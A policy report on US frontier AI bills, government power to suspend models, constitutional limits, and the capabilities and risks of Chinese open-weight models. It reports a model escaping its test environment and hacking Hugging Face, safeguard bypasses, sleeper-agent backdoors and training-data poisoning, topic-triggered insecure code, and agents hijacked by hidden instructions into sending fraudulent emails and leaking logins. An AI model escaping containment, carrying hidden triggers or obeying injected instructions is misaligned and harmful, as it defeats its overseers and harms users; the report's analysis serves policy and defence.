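Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two proposals from early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would require the least, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

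Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could require them everywhere.

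The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities.

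Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency power would start almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs reserved that power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments.

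The narrower AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Reps. Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Homeland Security Secretary could order them to use it after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the response would match the severity of the incident, but the announcement mentions no time limit or appeal. A kill switch would also do little to control open-weight models once people have downloaded them.

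There are other drafts. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate proposal from September that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block models and an override of state laws. Anthropic has also given lawmakers a draft. *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives its thresholds for blocking a model as 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop legally than it is now. Anthropic would have to obey any such law, so it has a reason to prefer a narrow one.

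None of this is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the Senate had no timetable for its AI bills. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the end of this Congress in early January 2027.

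### Arguments for tighter control

Frontier models can now break into real computer systems. Lieu's office cites GPT-5.6 Sol, which escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence of what such models can do, but weaker evidence for controlling releases, because it happened during a test and a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented it. It does support regulating a company's internal use of its models, which both the SAFE AI Act and the July version of the FRONTIER Act cover.

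Safeguards also fail, as Anthropic concedes. If only a filter keeps customers from using a dangerous ability, the public has an interest in what happens when someone gets past it. Requiring perfect filters would stop nearly every release, as Anthropic says, but a regulator could instead ask how much a user gains when a filter fails. The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting takes roughly this approach.

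Delaying a model's wider release gives defenders time to find and patch flaws before attackers can use it. This works only while attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. By June, according to Anthropic's tests, a Chinese model could already find the flaws at issue. A delay is therefore much more useful for a model far ahead of its rivals than for one that has only caught up.

Finally, the people harmed by an attack have usually not agreed to the risk. A developer keeps the revenue from an early release but bears only part of the harm if the model helps someone shut down a hospital, so it will tend to accept more risk than the public would. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies told Senate leaders that AI companies should not write their own safety rules. The coalition asked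 for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

Opponents of review before release can argue that liability would serve the same purpose without requiring anyone's permission, because developers who have to pay for harm will be more careful. The Institute for Security and Technology agreed that liability for severe harm would give a developer's other duties real consequences, but noted that the blueprint it was assessing stated this only as a principle, with no workable standard. Liability also applies only after the damage has happened, and a company cannot pay out more than it has.

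### Arguments against tighter control

Every review delays a product that most customers would use harmlessly. A month is a long time in this industry, and delays hurt hospitals and universities as well as developers. Congress could reduce the delays by requiring reviews for only a few models and letting a release go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That requires a capable agency, but the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director.

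Restrictions also take tools away from defenders, who follow the rules, while attackers look for ways round the restrictions. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter about the Fable suspension, and according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), they agreed with Anthropic that defenders routinely used such abilities. Tiering access by user answers much of this objection, if independent researchers and small firms can qualify for the higher tiers. If officials and developers admit only organisations they already know, many good defenders will get the weaker product.

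Large companies can also pay for auditors and lawyers, and wait a month, more easily than smaller rivals can. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by putting its heaviest duties on the richest developers. However, the July text lets officials raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. A developer that learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power could therefore fall outside the bill altogether.

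Political discretion is harder to fix. Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security before making a finding, but the Secretary appoints that official and does not need their agreement. The person deciding would still be a political appointee, so a company that has quarrelled with the administration would have to rely on the written reasons and the hearing for protection.

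Users who lose access to an American model can also turn to one the US government does not control. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders extend to models trained largely on a suspended model's outputs, but they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them. A Chinese laboratory that had already distilled the suspended model could still offer the resulting model.

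These objections count most against a general approval requirement, which would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and less against a power to stop a single model for a few weeks with written reasons. That power can still do political damage, so the procedure for using it matters as much as the threshold.

### Is the voluntary framework already a licensing system?

The fullest case that the government now licenses frontier models in practice is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) by Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let officials set the standards for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when everyone else does. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch, but its chief executive,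 Sam Altman, announced a limited preview instead, calling it "bad news" and attributing it to the government's request. Conner argues that OpenAI had drawn the obvious lesson from Anthropic's case.

A licence normally combines a rule against acting without permission with an official who can grant it. For GPT-5.6, there was an official who could give permission but, as far as anyone knows, no rule that required OpenAI to get it. Whether the government's request amounted to a licence requirement therefore depends on whether OpenAI could safely have ignored it. The best evidence that it couldn't is the warning that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave laboratories in July. Hashim and colleagues, who want stricter regulation, take a similar view, describing the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does.

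Defenders of the order can point to the companies that accepted the August framework and to the order's disclaimer of licensing, though the disclaimer is weak evidence after what Commerce did to Anthropic. A better argument is that the government has rarely compelled companies to comply. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours before turning to export controls. On that account, Anthropic was an exception because it had refused, and the normal process remained voluntary. Conner concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos.

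The charge of "licensing in practice" would look much weaker if a developer released a covered frontier model over officials' objections and suffered no consequences. No such case is publicly known, and until one appears, the phrase fairly describes how the government treats the most cyber-capable closed models. It does not fit open-weight models, which the framework exempts, or the many companies whose models are less advanced. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on AI, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If a company misses that date, the administration's response will show how voluntary its requests are.

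Conner fears that the present arrangement invites abuse. In Conner's two hypothetical examples, officials secretly give one political party early access before an election, or hold back a model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

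People who oppose all licensing may agree with this account of the problem and still oppose legislation, because informal pressure can end with the administration that applies it, while a statute would give every later administration a firmer power to stop models. However, the export-control power already exists, with no fixed time limit and no duty to publish reasons. Congress could add both without creating any power to approve releases.

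### The Atlantic Council proposal, applied to Fable 5

Like the Center for American Progress, the Atlantic Council accepts that the government will sometimes need to suspend a model. It wants Commerce to publish the criteria for doing so, including the notice period and how to appeal, and Congress to then put them into law. CISA would supply threat information, CAISI would evaluate models, and BIS would enforce restrictions only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. The finding would have to show "broad, ongoing harm" and reach the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. Orders would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence.

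Under these rules, the report from Amazon's researchers would have gone to CAISI first. Its evaluators would have checked the bypass against a published line between a bug that a company can patch and a national security emergency. Anthropic's comparison suggests that the bypass would not have counted as an emergency if officials had based that line on what Fable added beyond other public models. It might have counted if they had based the line on whether users could get past the safeguards on a model as capable as Mythos.

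CAISI would then have written its finding. Kessler says the government did evaluate the risks, so some of the material may already have existed. But neither side has publicly described any harm from the bypass, let alone harm that was broad and ongoing. Read literally, the Atlantic Council's standard would have prevented the order. It would also prevent the government from acting on a much worse bypass until someone had used it. The FRONTIER Act's test, a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, suits an emergency better.

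The next step would have been a notice period. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with the actual order. A few days' notice would have let its customers prepare, and might have let the company find a way to cut off fewer people. It might not have been long enough to fix the problem, since Anthropic first described its new classifier on 30 June, eighteen days after the letter.

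Under the proposal, if an order had been issued on the evening of Friday 12 June, the committees would have received the finding by Sunday evening. The House committee instead questioned Kessler about it in July, after the controls had ended. Anthropic could also have appealed against a written document instead of negotiating in private. But the proposal names no court or deadline for that appeal, and a slow appeal would have been useless in a dispute that lasted less than three weeks.

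The 30-day limit would not have directly shortened the suspension, because it would have expired on 12 July and Commerce lifted the licence requirement on 30 June. A fixed end date might have strengthened Anthropic's negotiating position, because the company could have waited for it. To shorten a suspension like this one, Congress would need a limit closer to one or two weeks, renewable if the government produced more evidence.

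The proposal would not have helped with GPT-5.6, because its safeguards apply to formal orders and OpenAI delayed the model after a request. Strict rules for orders could even encourage officials to make more requests. Congress could discourage this by requiring agencies to tell the same committees, within the same 48 hours, about any request to withhold or delay a model. The Atlantic Council sees a related danger in voluntary testing, where companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can trigger enforcement. It argues that the thresholds for review should therefore not depend on what companies volunteer.

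### Constitutional limits on approval before release

A law requiring approval before a model is released would face a challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone can hear it. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not make a cryptographer get an export licence before publishing encryption source code. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. But other appeals courts have since agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

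Nobody reads a model's weights the way programmers read source code to learn from one another, and customers of a closed model never receive the weights. A free-speech challenge to access controls would do better to rely on the model's answers, which are words that customers asked to receive. The law on whether those answers count as speech is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

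If a model's answers count as speech, an approval system would need tight deadlines. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and obtain a prompt ruling from a judge. An open-ended review would probably fail that test. Courts are more lenient when a law regulates what software does, such as breaking into computers, rather than what it expresses. Even then, a judge might ask why the government had to block a whole model if filters could stop the dangerous answers.

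The First Amendment places some limits on informal requests. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress views the officials dislike. That rule would cover the secret demands about a model's political content that Conner worries about, but it would help much less against a request based on a model's hacking ability.

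The president also needs authority from Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without that authority. Export law may reach foreign users, but it does not require a developer to get permission before selling a model to Americans. Companies have limited ability to challenge the scope of export controls in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under the act from the general law on judicial review of agencies. They can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute.

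Secret evidence raises a question of due process. The government once ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up its wind farms on national security grounds. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A developer that lost a major product because of a classified benchmark could make a similar claim.

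Congress has much more freedom than the president. It can let an agency decide which models to approve, as long as the statute gives the agency a principle to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for lacking such a principle since 1935. The FRONTIER Act's casualty and damage figures would probably meet this requirement. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities is broader, but the courts have accepted comparably broad powers before. A law that relied on private assessors would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if an official kept the final decision, because Congress cannot give regulatory power to private parties without supervision.

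The congressional override that the Center for American Progress suggests would give Congress less power than it appears to. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Both chambers would have to pass a measure and send it to the president, who could veto it to protect the administration's order. An automatic expiry date would end the order without a vote, and the government would have to justify renewing it.

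## How good are Chinese open-weight models, and who in America uses them?

Tight control of closed American models achieves less if customers can download something nearly as good from China. Evaluators usually express the difference as a lag, the time between the release of an American model and that of a Chinese model that performs about as well. Independent estimates in 2026 ranged from about four to eight months, depending on the skill and the Chinese model tested.

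### The eight-month estimate

The estimate of eight months comes from CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing body, which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which examiners use to work out how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the students are AI models. The chance *p* that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

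p = σ(θ − δ)

The function σ turns that difference into the probability that the model solves the task, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight.

On the resulting scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times V4's. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

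The overall score hides large differences between tests:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
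| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

V4 came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests. It fell far behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and on the abstract reasoning and hacking tests. The mathematics scores are so close to 100% that they barely distinguish strong models from each other.

CAISI's figure is a better guide to unfamiliar work than DeepSeek's own figures, which made V4 look only about two months behind, level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, while DeepSeek chose which results to report. A company that only needs answers to standard science questions or fixes for ordinary bugs would notice a much smaller gap than CAISI's figure suggests.

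### Cyber capability

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Within a week of the release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

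K3 did worse on a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best models managed to run their own code in about 20 of 41 cases, while K3 never did. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models' scores reflect more capability than an ordinary customer can get.

Zhipu narrowed the gap a month later. It announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, and the House committees take their figure for the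 gap from this comparison.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but other evaluators also rated GLM-5.3 highly. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

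In July, in its first public analysis of the gap, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability, depending on the task. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on short, narrow tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one from the previous November. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

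On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. It performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, though neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic had stronger models by December, but K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, and anyone can now run it without safeguards.

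Cyber skill may spread quickly because it is easy to check. An attack either works or fails, so a developer can let a model try thousands of times and reward the successes. Much programming can be checked the same way, and Zhipu concentrated on programming. It described GLM-5.3 as a coding model with "emergent cyber capabilities", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. KrASIA also reported that the model ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects.

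However, Chinese models do not always come closest to American ones in cyber skill, which was one of DeepSeek V4's weakest areas in April. Some of the difference between the eight-month and five-month figures therefore comes from comparing V4, a general model, with a later Zhipu model built for coding.

Among open-weight models alone, the Chinese ones are ahead. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed for their November report.

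### The House investigation

The most detailed public account of American use is a joint report that two House committees published on 20 November 2026. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, led the investigation. They wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and to DoorDash in July. The DoorDash letter cited a post on X by Andy Fang, one of the company's founders, according to *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

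All three companies handed over documents and briefed committee staff. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the committees also consulted frontier AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed-door meetings with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics. They received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence behind its warnings. Some of the developers they consulted may benefit if American companies stop using Chinese models.

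The report is most useful for what the three companies disclosed about themselves. Airbnb said it uses customised Qwen models to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash engineers had tried models from at least six Chinese companies. According to Bot Mutiny, DoorDash counted 25 Chinese model families in "non-trivial" use, meaning each had cost $5,000 or more to run. That threshold is low for a large company, so the count may include small projects. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

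These disclosures can't show how common Chinese models are in American business. The report calls the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and all three had already attracted attention for using Chinese models.

### Downloads, tokens and the "80 percent" figure

Nobody has a reliable count of the American companies that use Chinese models. A company can download the weights without paying or telling the developer, so most of this use doesn't appear in sales figures. Analysts rely instead on download counts and on traffic through services that connect customers to many models.

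Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading open-model repository in the year before the House report. That figure is worldwide, and downloads are a poor measure of use. A single downloaded copy may never be opened or may serve millions of customers, and automated systems download the same files repeatedly.

Token share is closer to actual use because it counts the text that models process. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, studied its own traffic with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *State of AI* (2025). Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1 percent of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks, and averaged about 13 percent over the year the study covered.

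Their share has probably grown since. The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, covering a 2026 report by a congressional advisory commission, said that models from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax dominated the usage rankings on OpenRouter and the model host Hugging Face. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models and prices, and many are outside the United States. Large American companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and that traffic doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data.

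Estimates by Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, imply that between 16 and 24 percent of the start-ups pitching to the firm used a Chinese model. He told *The Economist* in August 2025 that a start-up using an open model had about an 80 percent chance of using a Chinese one, and later explained that only 20 to 30 percent of the start-ups used open models at all. The first estimate is the source of the often-repeated claim that 80 percent of American start-ups use Chinese models.

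Casado was giving an investor's impression of companies seeking money from one firm, and did not present it as a survey. His remark is also more than a year old. It suggests that Chinese models were already the usual choice among start-ups that wanted an open model, but it does not cover established companies.

### Why companies choose them

Companies that use Chinese models mostly give practical reasons. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. Anysphere's co-founder Aman Sanger said the company had compared several base models for its Composer 2 coding model and Moonshot's had performed best. Anysphere then trained the model much further, and said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model.

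The House committees also found that low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption. Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, as saying that companies would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money upfront.

CAISI compared the cost of running V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. V4 was cheaper on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Using a mid-level model for work that doesn't need a frontier one saves more, and cheap closed American models offer much of that saving too.

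Customisation may therefore matter more than price. Airbnb can train Qwen on its own support cases, and Anysphere could not have built its product the same way on a closed model.

Prices may also rise. According to the House committees, state investment funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Some of their newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so a company that uses one version for free may have to pay for the next.

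### The distillation dispute

The committees argue that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. Anthropic made the most specific accusation in February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies partly from IP addresses and request metadata.

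OpenAI told the House Select Committee the same month that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions by going through other companies' services. The US government backed these claims in the White House's April memo and the joint advisory in September. The advisory also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Yusuf Mahmood went further in *Written Testimony* to the Select Committee in April, calling the campaigns "state-backed", which implies support as well as knowledge.

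Outsiders can't fully test any of this. Anthropic published totals and described its methods, but didn't publish the records behind them. Still, two competing companies and three federal agencies have made similar accusations, and the companies can see traffic on their own servers that nobody else can. Large-scale distillation very likely took place, but how much it helped is much less certain.

DeepSeek has answered part of the charge. In a 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model, it said it had not deliberately trained the underlying base model on OpenAI's answers, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many such answers and that the model might have learned from them indirectly. This reply covers models from around the start of 2025, not V4. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times called the House inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American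 companies, but neither point addresses the evidence about fake accounts.

There is less public evidence about Kimi K3. Anthropic's figures for Moonshot support a charge against the company more than against K3, because Anthropic published them five months before the model came out. NVIDIA's model card for K3 lists the model's training data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from American models.

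The advisory describes billions of tokens, far fewer than the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024, so distilled answers could supply only a small part of a model's general knowledge. But a small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or use tools. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, and the models became much better at mathematics.

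V4's strong scores on familiar benchmarks and weak ones on unfamiliar tasks are what one would expect if it had imitated other models, but also if DeepSeek had prepared it for popular tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at building cyberattacks. American models usually refuse to help build them, so their answers would contain few examples to copy.

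GLM-5.3 is harder to explain this way. It was nearly as good at building attacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, so Zhipu would have struggled to collect that model's answers. Zhipu could have learned from other strong models, and it may also have developed much of the skill through its own training.

Chinese developers can also buy training data legally. The House report cites a *Forbes* estimate that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year from selling it to Chinese laboratories. Distillation probably saved Chinese companies time and money, especially in the later stages of training, but the public evidence does not suggest that their models are mainly copies.

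### Chips and the pace of releases

Better protection against distillation would affect one source of Chinese progress, and computing power is another. In April, the House Select Committee on China argued that China's weakness in chipmaking left its developers dependent on foreign cloud computing and held back their models. The new chip rule that took effect in November restricts that supply.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources cited by *The Business Times* in November 2026. The rule may not cut off access completely, and Moonshot might make up part of the shortfall with Chinese chips.

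If the estimate is right and American developers keep their current pace, Moonshot's models would fall further behind the frontier, and American companies that rely on them would wait longer for better versions.

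## What risks do Chinese open-weight models carry?

The risks of Chinese open-weight models have different causes, though critics usually list them together. Some arise because the developer is Chinese, some because anyone can download the weights, and some only when the model runs on servers in China. The evidence for these risks also varies widely in quality.

### Data reaching China

DeepSeek's app and website send what users type to the company's own servers. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that Americans' data travelled to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company. The committee called the app and website a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", CyberScoop reported.

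None of this applies to a copy on an American server, because the weights are a file of numbers and can't send anything to Beijing by themselves. Some risk remains when a company lets the model act as an agent with access to email or a web browser, because it could send confidential information to the wrong person. The company can limit that risk by restricting what the agent can connect to.

This risk therefore depends almost entirely on where the model runs. On privacy alone, a Chinese model running on a company's own machines may be safer than a closed American one, because the prompts stay on those machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private hosting among the benefits of open weights.

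### Slanted and censored answers

Moving a model to an American server does not change its political training. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.)

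The slant also depends on the language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these scores can't be compared with DeepSeek's. They suggest that an American company using the model in English would see much less of the slant than someone using it in Chinese.

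The slant comes from the developer being Chinese, and open weights make it easier to correct. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But customers have no reason to look for a slant if nobody has disclosed the product's Chinese origin. The slant matters little in a chatbot that handles refunds, but far more in a tool that summarises news or helps students with history.

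### Less secure code

Political training may also affect non-political work. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published a test of whether DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Its researchers ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results. They kept the programming tasks the same and added irrelevant details, such as where the customer was based.

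When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, about 27% of R1's answers contained security flaws, compared with about 19% when the prompt included no such details.

The title of a 2025 brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias*, raised the possibility of sabotage. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training R1 to follow the party line had given the model negative associations with certain words, which worsened its work on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

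CrowdStrike's explanation is more plausible, because a saboteur would gain little from a flaw that appears only somewhat more often and that anyone can measure. Under either explanation, the flaw is in the weights, so running the model on a different server doesn't remove it. The 19% figure matters at least as much to an ordinary business, which has to check the model's code whether or not the prompt mentions Tibet. CrowdStrike tested a model from early 2025, so its figures may not hold for newer ones such as GLM-5.3.

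### Hidden behaviour planted in training

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor could write sound code for years and then insert a flaw when the trigger appeared.

Developers can build such a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Later standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

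Outsiders may also be able to plant a backdoor in a model without the developer's knowledge. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, describes research by Anthropic and AISI in which as few as 250 poisoned documents did this to a model with 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and the largest Chinese models are more than a hundred times bigger. But the larger models in the study needed roughly the same number of documents as the smaller ones.

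Developers collect much of their training text from public websites. Staheli (2026) told a congressional commission in *Diane Staheli Testimony* that an attacker can leave material on these sites for developers to collect. An American model could therefore contain a backdoor without its developer knowing.

CAISI, AISI and CrowdStrike have reported weak safeguards, political slant and flawed code in Chinese models, but no public evidence shows a deliberate backdoor in a released one. The House committees warned in November that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and their classified annex may contain more.

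The committees also examined Chinese military procurement records. IANS reports that a July tender for an army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The records show that the Chinese army finds these models useful, which is a reason to worry about the developers' loyalties but not evidence about the weights that Americans download.

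The lack of a known backdoor is only weak reassurance, because testing is poor at finding one. If a model reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible triggers just five units long, too many for anyone to test. A model with a backdoor can also pass the leading safety benchmarks, since they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

Examining a model's internal activity is more promising. In 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that fairly simple measurements of this activity could reveal when their own sleeper agents were about to misbehave. But they knew what they had planted, and a hostile developer's backdoor might look different. Testing may find a backdoor, but it can't show that a model has none, so a company that wants protection has to review the model's output and limit what it is allowed to do.

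The Chinese government could pressure a developer to plant a backdoor, which is a reason to worry more about Chinese models than about most others. Open weights don't add to this risk, and they at least let outsiders inspect the model for backdoors.

### Hijacked agents

AI agents read emails, documents and web pages that strangers may have written. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in that material to make the agent follow them instead of the user's. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models tested. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, downloaded and ran malicious software, and gave away login details.

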